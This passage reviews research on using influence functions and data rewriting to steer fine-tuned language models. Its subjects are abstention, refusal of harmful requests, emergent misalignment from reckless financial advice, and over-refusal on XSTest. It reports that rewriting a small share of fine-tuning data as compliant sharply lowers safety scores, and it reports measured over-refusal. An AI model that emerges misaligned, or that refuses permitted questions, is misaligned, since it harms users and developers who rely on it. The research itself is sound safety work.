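Other ordinary behaviours have proved much harder to filter out. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied behaviours that a version of OLMo 3 showed after fine-tuning, such as using bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked about 25,000 fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC, two activation-based methods, and a language model that rated each example. Removing the top 10 or 25 per cent generally had no more effect than removing random examples, although filtering did reduce refusals.

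They first checked the same methods on emergent misalignment, by mixing 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Each method removed 6,000 examples:

| Ranking | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining, % |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7 |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9 |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2 |
| Shift in activations | 4,058 | 6.1 |
| Probe on activations | 4,583 | 2.7 |
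| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0 |

Influence functions did poorly even here. Ranking by shift in activations removed fewer bad examples than EK-FAC did, but left half as many misaligned answers. In this experiment, EK-FAC therefore missed some of the examples that mattered most, which an influence score is supposed to find. Kowal and colleagues report success with ordinary influence functions, but the two set-ups differ in too many ways to identify why the results disagree.

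The ranking may not have been the problem for the broad habits. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone brought out many of the same behaviours, although code has little to do with validating feelings. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model learned these habits in an earlier stage of training, and that almost any assistant-style fine-tuning data draws them out. If so, there is no small set of responsible examples to remove.

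### Deleting, doubling or rewriting the same examples

Li and colleagues also found that influence functions performed poorly on language models. But when deleting the selected examples fails to correct a behaviour, the ranking may have picked the wrong examples, or deletion may be a weak way to use the right ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues separated these explanations in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* by applying several interventions to the same examples.

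The behaviour was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. For the query, the researchers collected 300 such questions and had a language model write a short abstention for each, in varied wording and without mentioning the subject. One question was how long it will be before AI takes over the world, and in the sample answer the model declined for lack of information.

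The researchers fine-tuned four open models, OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B, on the same 64,000 examples. They used EK-FAC to select the 1,600 examples most helpful for abstention and the 1,600 most harmful to it, each set making up 2.5 per cent of the data. In one harmful example, the prompt asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response confidently compared them.

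For each group, they retrained the model from the same starting point, with the examples in the same order, after making one of four changes:

- deleting the group
- doubling its weight in the loss
- replacing its responses with abstentions, drawn from a pool of 80
- replacing its responses with statements of willingness, drawn from a pool of 20

Both kinds of rewriting left the prompts unchanged. Each change was also applied to randomly chosen examples as a control. A separate language model judged the results on 1,800 test questions.

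Deletion and doubling had unstable effects on all four models. They did not reliably do better than the same change to random examples, and sometimes moved abstention the wrong way. Using other weights did not produce a consistent pattern, and neither did changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600. Rewriting moved behaviour in both directions, and its effect generally grew with the number of examples. The table shows recall, the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, after rewriting responses as abstentions:

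| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

On OLMo2-7B, rewriting the harmful examples raised recall by 16.4 points, five times the gain from rewriting random ones. On Gemma3-4B, rewriting the harmful examples worked hardly better than rewriting random ones, while rewriting the helpful examples produced a large gain. This may be partly because Gemma's harmful examples overlap unusually often with the other models' helpful examples.

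### A guide to where, but not to how much

An influence score describes what happens when an example gets more or less weight with its original response. Rewriting changes the example's gradient, so the score makes no prediction about it. Let s(z) be the estimated effect on log-likelihood of giving example z more weight, and let z̃ be the same prompt with a new response. Up to a common factor, the formula predicts these changes:

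| Intervention | Predicted change in f |
|---|---|
| Doubling the weight of z | s(z) |
| Deleting z | −s(z) |
| Rewriting z as z̃ | s(z̃) − s(z) |

Suppose a harmful example scores −2 and would score 3 if an abstention replaced its answer. The formula predicts a gain of 2 from deleting it and 5 from rewriting it. Rewriting a helpful example whose score goes from 2 to 3 would gain only 1. Luo and colleagues scored the rewritten examples on the original model and found the same pattern, with the harmful examples changing sign and shifting the most. Bayesian influence functions also gave the abstentions higher scores than the original responses throughout training.

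The formula gives a plausible account of why rewriting works, but its most direct prediction failed in the experiment. It predicts that deleting harmful examples or doubling helpful ones will increase abstention, and neither did so reliably. The true effects may be too small to detect, since the other 62,400 examples still train the model to answer and training is noisy. In either case, the ranking is of little help to a developer who needs to know what deletion will do.

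Rewriting the examples that the same ranking picked out did have an unusually large effect, which is evidence that influence is a good way to choose examples to rewrite. The comparison used the same number of random examples and gave them the same new responses, so the difference must come from the choice of prompts. The sign of the score seems to matter less than its size. On OLMo2-1B, choosing examples by the absolute value of the score encouraged abstention about as well as using the signed ranking.

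### Other ways to choose the examples

Luo and colleagues compared the signed ranking with eight alternatives on OLMo2-1B: absolute influence, TRAK, plain gradient products, gradient similarity, gradient length, a probe on activations, loss and random choice. The signed and absolute influence rankings had the largest lasting effects when the new responses were abstentions, and most of the others stayed close to random choice.

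The probe, the most informative alternative to influence, selects prompts that the model represents internally as unanswerable. For discouraging abstention, it worked about as well as influence in one comparison and faster at first in another, though that advantage faded. For encouraging abstention, it added little, probably because many of the examples it selected already contained abstentions. The probe also scored influential examples as more unanswerable than average, but not as the most extreme.

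Luo and colleagues left out two obvious baselines. One is having a language model choose the examples, which was the best method in Rosser and Lee's test on financial advice. The other is training directly on the 300 queries and their sample answers, as the evaluations of FastIF and LANCET did with theirs. Either might achieve much the same result without computing influence.

A small model may be enough to compute influence. Examples chosen using OLMo2-1B's rankings were also effective for the other three models, although the effects were sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger than with each model's own ranking. The two OLMo2 models shared 41.5 per cent of their helpful examples and 49.5 per cent of their harmful ones.

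### Over-refusal and safety

Teaching a model to abstain more often can also make it decline questions it should answer. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the harmful examples for OLMo2-7B, the percentage of abstentions that were appropriate (precision) fell from 77.0 to 67.7. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70 per cent, so the extra correct abstentions roughly offset the extra mistakes, which is no improvement for a developer who cares equally about unneeded abstentions and failures to abstain.

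The change was fairly specific. Gains were largest on questions with unknown answers or false premises, the two kinds in the query, and much smaller on subjective questions and questions that lacked necessary context. Rewriting random examples affected the latter two categories relatively more. On OLMo2-1B, scores on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning changed little. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 38.7 to 36.2 per cent when the new responses were abstentions, but rewriting random examples had a similar effect.

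Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B for refusal of harmful requests, using 300 harmful requests as the query. The table shows the average score on five safety benchmarks, where higher is safer. The model trained on the original data scored 80.5.

| Change to the 1,600 examples | Helpful | Harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 79.2 | 79.8 | 77.2 |
| Weight doubled | 78.6 | 80.0 | 79.9 |
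| Rewritten as refusals | 84.9 | 81.8 | 79.7 |
| Rewritten as willingness to comply | 45.5 | 54.9 | 54.9 |

Deleting and doubling examples again did not have the predicted effects. Deleting harmful examples should have made the model safer, and deleting helpful ones should have done more damage than deleting random ones. Rewriting examples had larger effects, but the evidence for the ranking is weaker than it was with abstention. Rewriting the helpful examples moved the average further in both directions than rewriting random ones. But rewriting the harmful examples with compliant responses lowered safety no more than rewriting random examples the same way.

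Small changes to fine-tuning data can badly damage a model's safety even when the examples are not chosen by ranking. Rewriting a random 2.5 per cent of the examples lowered the safety score from 80.5 to about 55.

Refusal training also led to worse results on XSTest, which checks for exaggerated caution. The score fell from 51.6 to 25.2 when the helpful examples became refusals, a drop Luo and colleagues attribute to over-refusal. But the score fell to the same 25.2 when those examples became expressions of willingness to comply, so over-refusal cannot explain every drop on that benchmark.

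### Why deletion works in some experiments and fails in others

Deletion has clearly worked in some cases. Ladhak and colleagues made invented names much rarer, and Kowal and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment on every dataset. In both cases a recognisable kind of example caused the behaviour, and the researchers could remove a large share of those examples. Half of each emergent-misalignment dataset was bad by design. Abstention probably depends on a much more diffuse pattern in the data. Luo and colleagues never deleted more than 5 per cent of the data, which may have left many similar examples behind.

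The amount removed may also explain the conflicting results on refusal. Rosser and Lee filtered out refusal by removing 10 or 25 per cent of their data, while Luo and colleagues found that deleting 2.5 per cent made no consistent difference. The two studies also used different models and training data, so only a test of both amounts on one model would settle this.

It also matters how precisely the removed data is chosen. Coalson and colleagues achieved little by deleting whole documents but nearly halved toxicity by skipping 2 per cent of the tokens. They used different models and scoring in the two tests, but the gap is large enough to suggest that deleting documents achieved little partly because the documents were poorly ranked.

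Penalising or rewriting examples has a stronger effect than deleting them because it adds a training signal instead of only removing one. After an insult is deleted, the model still learns from other insults, whereas penalising it counteracts what they teach. Replacing a confident answer with an abstention works the same way. This would also explain why Rosser and Lee found that a model used bold formatting as often as before after they stripped it from their training examples. Plain text does not specifically train a model out of a habit it already has. Responses that demonstrate the opposite behaviour might, but for many habits it is unclear what such a response would be. Luo and colleagues limit their claims to behaviours such as abstention and refusal, where the opposite is easy to write.
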